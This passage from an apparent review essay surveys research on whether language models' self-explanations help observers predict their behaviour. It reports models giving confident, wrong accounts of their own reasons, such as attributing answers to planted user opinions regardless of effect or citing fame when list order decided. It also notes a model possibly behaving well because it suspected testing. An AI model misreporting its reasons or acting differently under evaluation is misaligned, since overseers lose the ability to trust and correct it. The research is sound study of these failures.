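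In the second, the model learned to write open-ended reports explaining its behaviour by imitating the investigator's reports. Observers then predicted the effects of edits with and without the new reports. Before training, the models' explanations made no difference. After training, they helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The smaller model also learned to attribute its answers to users' planted opinions, almost regardless of whether those opinions had changed the answers. It did so in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the answer and 82% of the cases where it hadn't, up from 1% in both before training.

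This result is better evidence about imitation than about rewarding prediction. The reports were about the model's own behaviour, but the loss compared each new report word by word with the investigator's text, as when an explanation head is trained on human rationales. Nobody tested the model's new claims and used the results in training. Counterfactual Simulation Training does test what the model writes, but its gains were small when the altered inputs went beyond planted cues, so it might not have done much better on material this varied.

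Strong observers are also hard to help, since they already predict well from the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues add that a largely correct explanation may not mention the particular edit the observer has to judge.

Unlike Li and colleagues, they found no sign that a model has special access to itself. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and vice versa. They suggest the effect may be fragile, or may need more data to appear on a broader task. If the finding holds, a developer could leave the original model unchanged and train a separate one to predict its behaviour.

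### The choice of altered inputs and observers

Every score of this kind depends on which inputs the researcher alters. In another of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show in a list of 14, in all of its responses, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's fame. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The fame explanation could therefore look highly predictive in an evaluation that replaced the other shows but kept the order, but would look badly misleading in one that shuffled the list.

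The type of task also matters. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the average gain was 43% for diabetes profiles and 6% for moral dilemmas. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) altered yes-or-no questions in seven ways, for instance by replacing a key term or contradicting an assumption. Which type of alteration made explanations look most useful depended on the observer. A weaker language model's accuracy rose by about 30 points with explanations, and a stronger one's by about 15.

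Explanations helped people much less. Hong and Roth had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers, and explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some volunteers abandoned a correct guess because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's answer. Most of the training methods use a language model as the observer, so their gains may not carry over to human readers.

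A varied set of alterations can rule out more false explanations than a narrow one, but only if it includes cases where the model's behaviour changes. *Self-CTRL* applied its method to Qwen3-8B, which rarely refuses anything, and the reward couldn't distinguish a precise rule about refusals from a vague one.

### Predicting the answer without stating the cause

An explanation can also help an observer for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced each model's explanations with those of a different model that had given the same answer. The gain for GPT-5 models fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other families kept an even larger share. About nine-tenths of the benefit came from information that another model could supply, such as which symptoms usually indicate heart disease. The remainder is consistent evidence that models add something when they explain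 themselves, but it is small.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports the same pattern for questions about short passages. Reasoning by Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised an observer's accuracy in predicting that model's own answers by 24.0 points, and other models' answers by 18.2 points.

Rewarding explanations for helping an observer predict the model's answers leaves part of the cause unknown, even when the explanations are about the model itself. The reasoning passes the test with the professor's opinion as long as it shows that the opinion decided the answer. The model might have treated the professor as an expert or simply copied the last option it read, and the observer would make the same prediction either way. Telling these apart requires another altered input, such as one that attributes the opinion to a child.

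This matters more to a developer who wants to correct the model than to a user who wants to know what it will do. A developer who believes that the model trusts experts too much would try to fix it differently from one who knows that it copies the last option. Measurements inside the model can help to distinguish such causes, which is one reason to combine Li and colleagues' targets with behavioural ones.

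Karvonen and colleagues point out that in their own test, anyone who can run the model on an altered input doesn't need an explanation to predict the result. They see the test as practice for questions that nobody can check by running the model again, such as whether it behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. No experiment has yet shown that training on checkable cases makes explanations accurate on questions that can't be checked this way.

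### A smaller role for human rationales

None of these methods needs a person to explain each item, but most of them start with a model that can already write readable explanations. Hase and Potts describe a typical starting point where about 80% of the reasoning on cued questions passes the observer's test and the model can repair 90% of the rest. A model that had never learned from human writing would have no explanations to repair. Human rationales can teach a model to write readable explanations, and training on its behaviour can then correct what those explanations claim.

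Fluent wording alone does little to help an observer predict a model's answers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a fixed template that quoted the most influential sentence of the passage raised the observer's accuracy by 10 to 17 points. When GPT-4o-mini turned the selected evidence into a fluent sentence, the gain was only about two points.

Human rationales also show what a good reason looks like, which a model's behaviour can't. The trained model's explanation of its answer to the donut question was more informative than the original one because it revealed a bad reason, deference to the user. Comparing such an explanation with a person's reason for the right answer would show a developer where the model's reasons differ from good ones. The words that e-SNLI's annotators highlighted could also help by suggesting which parts of an input to alter first. If removing "holds a stick"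 from the premise doesn't change the model's answer, the answer probably didn't depend on the reason that people gave.
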